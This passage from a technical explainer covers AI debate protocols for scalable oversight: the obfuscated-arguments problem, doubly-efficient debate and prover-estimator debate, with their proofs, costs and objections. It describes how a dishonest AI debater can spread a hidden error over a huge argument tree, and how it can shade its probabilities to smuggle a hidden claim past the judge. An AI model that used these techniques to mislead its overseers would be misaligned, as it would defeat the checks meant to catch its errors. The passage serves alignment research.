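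Bob can't always do this. Solving a proof-of-work puzzle, the kind used in cryptocurrencies, means finding an input for which a scrambling function gives a particular type of output. Producing a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one, so Bob has nothing to test Alice with. A reader also objected that Alice could answer "I don't know" to the new question. The reply was that this would count against her only if the two questions were of related difficulty, and that nobody knew how to state this condition in a useful form.

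### What the counterexample proves

The factoring example can be made precise for recursive debates in which Alice splits the claim, Bob chooses a subclaim, and Alice wins if the last claim is true. If products of two large random primes are hard to factor, then there is a question that both debaters can answer quickly, but on which a dishonest Alice beats any Bob with realistic computing power almost every time. This is because the last candidate is a factor of N whenever Bob wins, so if such a Bob won often, running the debate on a computer would be a fast way to factor N.

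This assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. It also doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, since a Bob with unlimited computing power can factor N. UK AISI describes the general problem as one where the honest side may need exponential time to refute an argument that took polynomial time to produce. The factoring example supports a slightly weaker claim, because the best known factoring methods are far too slow for a number this large but still faster than exponential.

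Other protocols can avoid the counterexample. Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument before Bob chooses, so she would have to list about 10³⁰⁸ candidates, which she can't do. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob answer with probabilities instead of having to locate the error.

The judge could also restore soundness by rejecting every long argument that might hide a flaw, but this would mean rejecting many correct arguments too. Barnes made this point in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem, because the difficulty is accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones.

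In 2020, Barnes and Christiano suspected that the loss would be large. They argued that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA (roughly NP with a judge who may flip coins), far short of the PSPACE or NEXP they had hoped for. They presented this limit as part of an analogy with complexity theory and did not prove it for human debates.

### How common are obfuscated arguments?

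Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that they believed would apply far beyond number theory. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F." Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. As long as neither debater knows whether A is true, neither can tell which assertion is false. Alice can split each assertion in the same way, using new statements. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are about a million final claims, and still only one is false.

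Barnes and Christiano also reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They gave examples about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments on such questions were no easier to check. Two honest arguments they wrote out already had around 30 claims each with less than half the tree expanded. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

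A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. This is difficult because an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems and feeling that this approach will get messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson. Much of what AI systems learn may be hard to justify in the same way. Christiano's example is unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing translated sentences. Patterns across a huge amount of text may give the model good reason to trust a translation without providing a compact argument that a person could check.

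This is the strongest argument for expecting the problem to be common, because it depends on how experts know things and not on a special property of primes.

In the 2025 discussion, Barnes herself gave some of the best reasons for doubt. She said it was plausible that her recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The recipe needs many statements relevant to the question that neither debater can settle, and a debater who understands the subject well may be able to settle most of them. She also thought that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

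Commenters on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gave two more reasons. First, an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many steps, which is easy with intervals of numbers but may be difficult in other subjects. A lie about a translation, for instance, might soon contradict itself. Second, when the task is to find the best option, Bob can often win by searching a little longer than Alice did. With factoring, searching longer doesn't help him until he finds the factor. Such all-or-nothing problems may be rare, or may have structure that a protocol could exploit.

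The physics debates are good evidence that people can construct these arguments, but they don't show how often AI systems would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in those debates and call it a likely result of training in some settings. But the debaters were people deliberately looking for dishonest strategies that win, not AI systems in training. Irving said in the 2025 discussion that later experiments on scalable oversight were too underpowered to detect the problem, and UK AISI still lists whether it arises in AI debates as an open question.

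It is also unclear how well hidden the errors in the physics arguments were. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find them, the answer was "not systematically."

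## Doubly-efficient debate

Doubly-efficient debate is a protocol in which an honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge checks a single step of the solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues described it in 2023 and published it in 2024. It is called doubly efficient because honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than that. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. These guarantees require one debater, Alice, to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check.

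### Checking one step of a full record

The debate starts from a set of instructions M that anyone could follow with answers from the human-judgment oracle. In the caffeine review, M is the plan for finding, filtering and analyzing the studies. Suppose that following M takes T steps. The debate then has three stages:

1. Alice writes a record of all T steps, including her prediction of what a person would say each time M calls for human judgment.
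2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and redoes the step, asking a person if the step calls for judgment. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

This works like the cross-examination in the circuit example, with the oracle as one more kind of gate. Bob can find a wrong step by following M himself and comparing the steps, whereas with an obfuscated argument he has to guess where the error is.

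This version assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. By the theorem, each honest debater then needs O(T log T) time, and the judge needs O(l log T) time and O(1) oracle queries, where l is the length of a question to the oracle. One query is enough. The factor log T comes from naming a position in the record, as with the gates of a circuit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the midpoint trick to prove a version without cross-examination. The debaters again need O(T log T) time, while the judge needs O(S log T) time and O(1) queries, where S is the memory M uses. Honest debaters had to do exponential work when the same trick was used in the PSPACE theorem only because those computations could be exponentially long.

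*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the purpose of debate with Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws. He put a few key phrases in them that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who voted for the laws didn't notice. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent could have pointed out those phrases.

### When Alice must find the solution herself

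Often nobody has a plan to give the AI system. A researcher might ask whether caffeine improves learning and tell the system to come up with a plan, justify it and carry it out. Complexity theorists call the plan and its justification a witness, meaning a proposed solution that someone else can check. M is now the procedure that checks the witness by going through the justification line by line and then executing the plan.

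Alice first writes down the witness, and the debate continues as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that in this version the debaters run in time O(T), and the judge runs in time O(l log T) and makes O(1) queries. But their proof only refers back to the previous theorem, which gives the debaters O(T log T), so it is safer to assume that bound here too.

These bounds count only the work Alice does after she has the witness. If a good plan exists but she can't find it, the theorem gives her no way to win.

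### When people disagree

Two people may disagree about whether a study has a "clear" flaw. The 2024 version of the paper therefore treats each answer from the oracle as a randomly chosen person's answer. Developers already model human ratings similarly when they use them to train language models. Because the oracle's answers are random, M gives the correct answer only with some probability, which the theorem assumes is more than 2/3.

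Randomness creates a new problem, because small errors can add up. If Alice's probabilities are off by 1/T at each of T steps, the final probability could be completely wrong, even though no single step looks suspicious. The theorem therefore covers only computations that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small errors can change the result. Let O be the real oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every question x,

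|P(M answers "yes" to x using O) − P(M answers "yes" to x using O′)| ≤ K × δ,

where δ is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of a "yes" on any single query. If K = 2 and every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the final probability is off by at most two.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast averaging many people's yes-or-no answers with checking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose 1,000 people have firm opinions, but each has a 0.1% chance of giving the wrong answer by mistake. The expected average moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the odd-or-even result has about a 43% chance of flipping, which makes it nearly random.

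For a majority vote, K can be anywhere in between. If 1,000 people each say "yes" with probability 70%, K is only about 4. If the probability is 50%, K is about 25, because a tiny shift in everyone's opinion can change the result. The theorem saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T, and in a vote among undecided people, K grows at the same rate as √T.

The condition is reasonable for many tasks. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defends a similar assumption by arguing that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that changes with a few of their answers is not very meaningful. But the theorem saves no human work on some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion holds only if people would answer "yes" to each of 1,000 questions, and they would. K is then 1,000, because the small chances of error on each question add up. The version with a fixed oracle does not have this problem.

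### Why the debaters flip coins together

If three quarters of people would say that a study is flawed, either "flawed" or "not flawed" is a valid entry in the record. Alice therefore states a probability at each step, and the debaters draw the answer at random using that probability.

If Alice drew the answers herself, she could pick the less likely one whenever it helped her. Each entry would look plausible, but the record as a whole would be extremely unlikely, as in the storm simulation that Irving and colleagues could not handle well in 2018. If Bob drew the answers, he would have the opposite incentive.

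Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part. For example, 0.62 and 0.71 add up to 1.33, which leaves 0.33. Alice gave a probability of 0.75 for "flawed", and 0.33 is below that, so the recorded answer is "flawed". If one debater picks a number uniformly at random and the other can't see it in advance, the result is uniformly random whatever the other picks. To keep the numbers secret, the protocol gets them from separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate.

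The debate then moves to the next step with this answer fixed. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record determines the outcome.

### How the judge tests an objection

When Bob objects to a probability, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who say "yes" with Alice's number. If the disputed step is ordinary computation, the judge can redo it without asking anyone.

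The paper sets two thresholds using d = 150K, rounded up. An honest Bob objects if his estimate differs from Alice's by at least 1/(2d). The judge then rules for Bob if the measured share differs from Alice's estimate by at least 1/(4d). For K = 1, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.17 percentage points. If Alice says 75% and Bob objects, she wins only if the measured share is between about 74.83% and 75.17%.

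A dishonest Alice can still misstate each probability slightly without risking an objection. This is the same as running M honestly with a slightly different population, whose answer probabilities differ from the real ones by less than 1/d on each question. By the Lipschitz condition, the final probability changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. After allowing for sampling error, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if she is right and at most 2/5 if she is wrong.

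The table lists the costs that the paper states for each version.

| Version | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, midpoint trick | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed answers, cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed answers, with a witness | O(T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Random answers, with or without a witness | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

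Shading may matter even when the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider an Alice who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants to suggest that poor maintenance is to blame. To do this, she can shift all her probabilities slightly in one direction. They prove that a shift of less than 1/(16d) hardly affects her chance of winning, while the amount of information in the record about the hidden claim can grow in proportion to the record's length. As a partial remedy, they let Bob also object to the average error over a stretch of recent steps. This catches smaller shifts if they persist, but the judge has to check more steps.

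### Twenty million human judgments

The paper's summary says that debate needs only "a constant number of queries" to human judgment. For random answers, the protocol specifies the number as r = 192 d² log 100. With K = 1 and the natural logarithm, this is

r = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

answers to settle a single objection. Holland and colleagues restate the protocol with the same constants. They declare that all their logarithms are base two, which would raise the number to 28.7 million, but the proof works with the natural logarithm. The standard bound it uses then gives the judge at most a 2% chance of a wrong ruling, which is all the proof needs.

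The protocol as written uses about 20 million answers, but debate doesn't inherently need this many. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper textbook bound, gives the same 2% with 3.3 million. The choice of d = 150K is also stricter than necessary. With d = 20K, the same proof still shows that Alice wins at least 59% of the time when she is right and at most 45% when she is wrong. Together, the two changes reduce the number of answers for K = 1 to about 59,000.

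"Constant" means that the number doesn't grow with the task's length, T. With the paper's constants, the protocol can save human work only on tasks that need more than about 20 million judgments. A caffeine review might need only 300, and people could make all of them.

The number grows with K², and K may be hard to determine for a real task. K can't exceed the number of human judgments in the task, but that limit doesn't help much. With 300 judgments, K could be as high as 300, which would make r about 1.8 trillion.

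That figure is also per debate. Raising the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 99% would take the majority verdict of about 130 debates, and up to 2.6 billion answers if Bob objects in all of them. Training also involves many debates. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the debaters to run without human feedback after training, when users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

The count also leaves out the debaters' predictions of human judgment. To estimate each probability, an honest debater draws 192 d² log(100T) simulated answers. For K = 1 and a million steps, that is about 80 million per step. A model that can state the probability directly could skip the sampling, but its answer would have to be accurate to within about 0.08 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming too much power for AI systems here, and they ask whether less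 accurate predictions could be enough.

When the answers are fixed, these numbers disappear and the judge asks only one question, so debate requires the least human work in the version that assumes people never disagree.

### What a computer has checked

The paper comes with a proof of the random-answer theorem in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Small errors in constants are easy to make in a proof like this one. For example, the written version has 48 in one exponent where the bound it cites gives 192. This doesn't affect the result, and the paper's advice to readers who are unsure is to "trust the formalized constants", which differ from those in the text.

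According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's documentation, the computer checked the proof that the honest side wins with the stated probability. The formal version counts only oracle queries when measuring time, and it leaves out memory. It also uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition, which applies to one question at a time and makes the theorem slightly stronger. The theorems for fixed answers and for witnesses have only conventional proofs, but these are short.

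The formal version also simplifies the coin flips. In the code that Irving shared with other Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), the protocol itself draws each random answer, so the computer didn't check the procedure in which the two debaters each supply a number. Irving called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". The theorem uses 3/5 for both completeness and soundness, which Irving explained are success probabilities that only need to be above 1/2. Soundness here is Bob's chance of winning when Alice is wrong, so 3/5 for Bob matches the paper's 2/5 for Alice.

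As *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains, Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the given statement. It can't check whether that statement matches what its author meant. Here, the statement contains an oracle whose answers are independent random draws, and it is disputed whether people's answers behave that way. Lean also can't determine K for a literature review or confirm that a language model predicts human answers accurately enough. The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it.

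### The price of writing everything out

The main limitation, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the debaters must be able to produce a complete argument that people could verify with enough time. An AI system may reach the right answer without having such an argument, or the argument may be far too long to write down.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a possible reply. Human judgment and AI systems are both forms of computation, and on a widely held view, any reasonable form of computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. So if an AI system can solve a problem in polynomial time, a human-checkable solution of polynomial length should exist too. Even if this is right, the solution may be too long to use in practice. If an AI system needs 10,000 steps and the length of the human-checkable version is the square of that, Alice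 has to write 100 million steps. If it is the cube, she has to write a trillion. A model may have learned a shortcut from its entire training data, and the full justification could be about as long as the data.

Recursive debate was supposed to avoid this work by expanding only the disputed parts. Doubly-efficient debate loses that advantage because Alice has to write out the full tree and Bob has to check it. With q subclaims per split and d splits, the number of claims rises from about q × d to about q^d. For ten subclaims and six splits, it rises from about 60 to about a million.

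The protocol therefore solves the obfuscated arguments problem only where the full argument is short enough to write out. The 2023 paper left open whether another protocol could give the honest side an efficient strategy without requiring a complete human-checkable argument of polynomial length.

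## Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is a recursive protocol with two debaters, Alice (the prover) and Bob (the estimator). Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the error in an obfuscated argument. Alice then decides where the debate continues. She gains only if she can tell whether Bob's estimates are too high or too low, which she can't do if neither debater knows where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026.

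### The rounds of the debate

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator, on the number of splits d, and on a number ρ that limits how delicate Alice's arguments may be. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
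4. The judge compares Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one his new estimates imply. If Alice named the right direction, she gains in proportion to the gap. If she named the wrong one, she loses the same amount, and if she said "about right", nothing happens. Bob gets the opposite of whatever Alice gets.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. After d splits, a person judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses according to the gap between this verdict and Bob's probability.

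Alice also earns a small reward at the start, proportional to the probability Bob gives her answer. The comparisons in step 4 take only arithmetic, so a person has to judge just one claim. In the 2025 version, a separate copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies any evidence the last claim refers to, which keeps Alice from tailoring that evidence to the debate.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and two splits, Alice can earn at most 1/64 at the start, 1/16 and 1/4 in the two comparisons, and 1 at the end.

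Suppose Alice claims that most of 60 studies are sound and find that caffeine improves learning. She is right, because 40 of them do. Bob wrongly gives her claim a probability of only 10%, but he is right about the other 20 studies. The debate could go like this:

| Stage | Bob's estimates | Alice earns |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% for the main claim | 1/64 × 0.10 ≈ 0.002 |
| First split, into 60 studies | 80% for each of the 40 supporting studies, which implies 20% for the main claim | 1/16 × 0.10 ≈ 0.006 |
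| Second split, of one such study | 95% for each true subclaim, which implies 80% for the study | 1/4 × 0 = 0 |
| Human judgment | 95% for the last claim, which the person finds to be true | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

Alice earns about 0.058 in total. She would have earned only 1/64, or about 0.016, if Bob had given her claim a probability of 100% from the start and stayed honest, so lying left him worse off overall.

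The growing stakes are what make this work. Let e₂ be Bob's error on the main claim, e₁ his error on the study and e₀ his error on the last claim. If Alice always continues with the subclaim where Bob is furthest off, errors of e₁ in the subclaims can move the implied probability of the main claim by at most 4e₁. The first gap is therefore at least e₂ − 4e₁, and the second at least e₁ − 4e₀. Her reward after the start is at least

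(e₂ − 4e₁)/16 + (e₁ − 4e₀)/4 + e₀ = e₂/16.

Bob can make his error smaller with each split, but the higher stakes fully offset the reduction. Including the reward from the start, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64 whatever Bob does. With d splits, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

### Stable arguments

The calculation depends on small errors in the subclaims having a limited effect on the claim above them. Take the correct answers to all the subclaims, and suppose that each answer is now wrong with a probability of at most ε. The July 2026 revision limits how much this can matter. A split is ρ-stable if

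P(the aggregator gives the wrong answer) ≤ ρ × ε.

Each ε is a marginal probability and describes one subclaim on its own. The errors can coincide in any way, so the bound has to hold even if many of them tend to occur together.

In the caffeine example, at least ten of the 40 supporting studies must be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each is wrong with probability ε, there are 40ε errors on average. Each loss of the majority uses up at least ten of them, so it can happen with probability at most 40ε/10 = 4ε. This is where ρ = 4 comes from. Other arguments about 60 studies give very different values:

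| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies support the claim, and all 60 do | 30 of 60 | 2 |
| Most studies support the claim, and 40 do | 10 of 40 | 4 |
| Most studies support the claim, and 31 do | 1 of 31 | 31 |
| All 60 studies must support the claim, and they do | 1 of 60 | 60 |

ρ can't be less than 1 for a claim that depends on its subclaims, because enough of them to overturn it could all be wrong at the same time. Li and colleagues show that ρ is the same quantity as fractional block sensitivity, a measure from query complexity.

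If the protocol is set up for ρ = 4 and only 31 studies support the claim, Bob can give the claim a probability of 0% and say that exactly one of the 31 studies is wrong. He can then give each study about a 97% chance of being right, which is consistent with 0% for the claim. After one round, his error is 31 times smaller, but the stakes are only four times larger. Alice's reward may be far lower than a stable argument would have given her, even though everything she said was true.

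Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that people should distrust a conclusion that depends precisely on many imprecise judgments. They point to scientific meta-analyses, where researchers often drop one study at a time to see whether the result changes. For software, a stable argument provides enough reliable tests that Bob can believe the code works even if he has doubts about each test. Alice needs only one stable way of splitting the claim, and training should lead her to choose it over the unstable ones.

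The argument is weaker for mathematics, where a correct proof may have a thousand steps and need every one. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the 2025 definition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof. The revised definition is no better for proofs. When all subclaims must be true, ρ equals q. With six splits into ten subclaims each, Alice's guaranteed reward is one ten-millionth of the largest stake, which is even less than Bob's one in a million chance of finding a single error by choosing blindly.

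### What the theorem guarantees

The two halves of the main theorem have different conditions. Completeness requires a stable way to split the claim, and Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up. If both conditions hold, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) even if Bob has unlimited computing power.

Soundness needs neither condition. Alice may split the claim in an unstable way, or into subclaims that nobody can answer, and a suitable Bob can still limit her average payoff to

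s/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where s is the share of questions that she answers correctly and η is an error term that Bob can reduce by using more computing power.

With ρ = 4 and two splits, Alice's reward is at least 0.0156 if she is always right and at most 0.0141 + η if she is wrong on one question in ten. Without η, the two bounds differ by about 0.0016, so honesty gives Alice, the Stackelberg leader, the higher reward as long as η is smaller than that.

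The requirement that Alice can answer every subclaim closes a loophole. When Thomas Kwa asked in the comments which claims might lack a stable argument, Irving warned in reply that without this requirement "you can do silly things". For example, one could use algebra to encode a problem so that there are always many independent pieces of evidence for the answer. The argument would then be very stable, but Alice might be unable to work out any of that evidence.

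Developers could also use the payoffs to check whether training has succeeded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if Alice has no stable argument that she understands, her average payoff falls below a known threshold, so a low payoff is a warning. A high payoff is harder to interpret, because the upper limit on Alice's reward applies only when Bob plays well. A badly trained Bob might let a dishonest Alice earn a lot.

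### Why Bob doesn't need to know where the error is

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold, and exactly one of them is false. Neither debater has any idea which one. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. He also says that exactly one is false, which is consistent with the 0% he gave the main claim.

Alice now picks a subclaim. Nine times out of ten it is true, and Bob's estimate is 10 points too low. One time out of ten it is false, and his estimate is 90 points too high. If she says "too low", her average gain is

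0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice does no better by saying "too high". If she splits the chosen subclaim in the same way, Bob can give each of the ten new ones a probability of 99%, and after six splits he can give each one 99.9999%. To gain anything, Alice would have to find the false claim herself, whereas in the older recursive debate Bob would have to find it.

The general proof uses computational indistinguishability. Two things are indistinguishable to Alice if every test she could carry out gives nearly the same average result on both. Bob's estimates can be very far from the truth and still be indistinguishable from it. In the example, one specific subclaim is false, but Bob spreads his doubt over all ten.

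This limits Alice's rewards because any method she has for predicting Bob's errors would be a test that distinguishes his estimates from the truth. The same holds for the comparisons between rounds. Applying the aggregator to the true answers gives the true answer to the claim above, so if Alice can't distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth in either round, she also can't predict which way the two rounds' estimates will disagree. That leaves only her reward at the start, which on average depends on how often she is right.

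Brown-Cohen and colleagues still have to show that a Bob of reasonable size can produce such estimates when the subclaims are too hard for either debater. They construct him like this:

1. Fix Alice's strategy, and let Bob start by treating all 2^q combinations of answers to the q subclaims as equally likely.
2. Look for a test, which may use Alice's strategy, that tells Bob's estimates from the true answers.
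3. If there is one, change Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that makes the test less successful.
4. Repeat until no such test is left.

This is a form of online gradient descent, which keeps making small corrections even if an adversary chooses what to correct next. A standard theorem bounds the number of corrections Bob can need. The bound depends on q and on how good the estimates have to be, but not on how hard the subclaims are. A circuit can produce Bob's estimates for any question by replaying these corrections, so its size is also bounded.

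The second step compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute, and the paper states that its algorithm "cannot be run". The proof shows that a small enough Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

### The error in the 2025 version

The first version, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues posted on 16 June 2025, used conditional probabilities. After Alice split a claim, the protocol went through the subclaims in order and used Bob's probabilities to draw a random answer to each. Each probability could depend on the answers already drawn. The definition of stability also limited Bob's errors for every possible sequence of earlier answers.

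This causes trouble with the ten subclaims, because Bob knows that exactly one is false. He has to give the tenth subclaim 100% if one of the first nine answers comes out "false", and 0% if all nine come out "true". But the draws are random numbers that give no evidence about which subclaim is false, so the tenth is 90% likely to be true in either case.

Alice can therefore always continue with the tenth subclaim, saying "too low" when Bob is at 0% and "too high" when he is at 100%. Her average gain, before multiplying by the stakes, is

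0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18,

although she knows no more than Bob does. Bob could ignore the draws and give every subclaim 90%. But then his estimates would imply a 35% chance that all ten are true, which contradicts the 0% he gave the main claim. With marginal probabilities he can stay at 90%, and Alice gains nothing on average.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the theorem. They are now the last three of the paper's six authors and also wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with Brown-Cohen. The table compares the two versions and omits smaller factors in the size of Bob's circuit.

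| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Authors** | Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras | The same three, with Chen, Li and Xun |
| **Stability limits errors in** | Conditional probabilities | Marginal probabilities |
| **Value of ρ** | Below 1; the main theorem uses 1/2 | At least 1 |
| **Growth of the stakes per round** | 8/ε | ρ |
| **Size of Bob's circuit** | 2^(2q)/η² | 2^(3q)/η² |

The new definition of stability is harder to satisfy. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies support a claim and each estimate may be off by 5%. If that limit holds regardless of the earlier answers, the errors can't cluster, and the chance of losing the majority is at most about one in 48,000. If it holds only for each study on its own, ten errors can occur together, and the chance can be as high as 20%. Honest arguments that easily met the old condition may therefore fail the new one.

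The change also affects a result that the 2025 version used to show that stable arguments exist. The result was that an argument has a stable version with ρ = 1/2 whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgment. The proof used majority votes, much as von Neumann did in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Under the revised definition, ρ can't be 1/2, so the result doesn't hold in that form.

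### The cost of Bob's estimates

The proof gives Bob a circuit whose size grows as

2^(3q)/η²,

again without smaller factors. Each gate of the circuit may consult a copy of Alice, so for AI systems a single gate could mean running an entire model. To make honesty pay, η has to be below 1/ρ^(d+1), so 1/η² is more than ρ^(2(d+1)).

Take q = 5 and a majority vote in which four of the five subclaims are true. Two of the four would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ = 2. With six splits:

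- 2^(3q) is 2¹⁵, or 32,768.
- 1/η² is more than 2¹⁴, or 16,384.
- The circuit has more than 500 million gates.

The full tree of this debate has only 5⁶ = 15,625 final claims, so Bob could check every one of them for much less.

The circuit becomes smaller than the tree only in much deeper debates. Each further split makes the tree five times as large and the circuit ρ² = 4 times as large. At this rate, it takes 53 splits for the tree to outgrow the circuit, and by then both have more than 10³⁶ parts. In general, the circuit can be smaller in the long run only if q is greater than ρ².

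A larger q makes the tree grow faster, but it also makes the circuit impossible to build. In Li and colleagues' example, a majority vote over 99 published papers, q is 99 and the first factor alone is 2²⁹⁷, or about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The factor is exponential in q because the construction tracks a separate probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers.

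So q has to stay constant as questions get longer. If q grew in proportion to the length n, Bob's circuit would grow exponentially with n, putting the honest debater under the burden that the protocol was meant to avoid. If q is constant, 2^(3q) is too, and its size doesn't affect the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Bob's effort "comparable" to Alice's in this sense.

All these numbers are upper bounds from a proof, and a trained model might find equally good estimates with far less computation. The 2025 version left open whether Bob needs such a large circuit. In the comments on the post, Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she doubted the protocol because a proof that small circuits exist may be too weak to matter in practice. That doubt is reasonable given the constants above.

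### Limits and objections

The guarantee holds on average over a set of questions. If Alice can hide a security flaw in her code on only one question in a thousand, and she is dishonest only on that one, her payoff drops by about a tenth of a percent. If Bob's error term is larger than that, he may never penalize her for it. In 2025, the protocol's designers believed that debate under these conditions could guarantee correctness only on average. Li and colleagues later disproved this with a protocol that works for each question separately.

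The guarantee also assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed before Bob's. In training, both change, and estimates that fool Alice at one point may not fool her later. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games and found that they settled into degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses of the estimator, and others ended in equilibria that conveyed no information. This is evidence that ordinary training may not bring the players to the right kind of equilibrium, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which only describes what happens once they have reached it.

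A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that in the model, both have the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one AI system or two very similar systems. If Alice is much stronger or very different, he expects she could make arguments that Bob can't counter. He suggested letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or her context, so that Bob knows what she knows. Gurkenglas replied that the paper didn't mention this assumption, and Irving agreed that it should have been more explicit.

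Charlie Steiner asked about people with a consistent bias, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable. Since Alice writes the subclaims, she could word them so that people's judgments contradict each other. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the human judge or for being inconsistent. Irving called this "a big issue" but separate from the question the theorem answers. Debate is a faster way to evaluate a huge tree of human judgments, and if those judgments are biased, even evaluating the entire tree would give a bad answer. He hopes for protocols that tolerate some kinds of systematic error, but prover-estimator debate has no such guarantee.

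*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* describes a related problem with the majority votes in the 2025 version, which arises when several pieces of evidence share a flaw. Suppose nine pieces of evidence are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, most of the nine will be wrong about once in 80 million cases. If all nine rely on the same faulty source, they will all be wrong together once in 100 cases. Checking any single piece would not reveal the difference, because its error rate is 1% either way.

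Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that no number of queries to human judgment can confirm that evidence is independent. The revised definition of stability allows for correlated errors in Bob's estimates, but if people are wrong about all the evidence at once, the debate will still confirm the wrong answer.

The most far-reaching objection came from Barnes, who first described the obfuscated arguments problem. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. She may have had in mind examples like the one about prime numbers. Alice can no longer gain by falsely claiming that a number is prime and splitting the claim into intervals. But she also fails if she argues this way about a number that really is prime, because her claim requires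 every interval to be free of factors. She needs a different argument, and for many questions there may not be one.

Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and expected the next version to have a new one. Irving agreed with her comment. The July 2026 revision keeps the title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem. "Mitigate" is more accurate than "avoid" because the protocol removes the reward for obfuscated arguments by also giving up on honest ones that are just as fragile.

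## A protocol that matches its own lower bound

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate without requiring Bob to estimate any probabilities. Instead, he picks subclaims at random, using a calculation to set the chance of picking each one. They also proved a lower bound, which shows that if people's judgments are available only through queries, checking such an argument takes about as many queries as their protocol uses.

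### How often to check each subclaim

Suppose everyone agrees that a drug works if one large trial is sound and at least two of three smaller studies support it. Alice says that the trial is sound and that all three smaller studies support the drug. If the drug doesn't work, she must be wrong about the trial or about at least two of the smaller studies. Bob can check only one of these four subclaims and doesn't know which ones are false.

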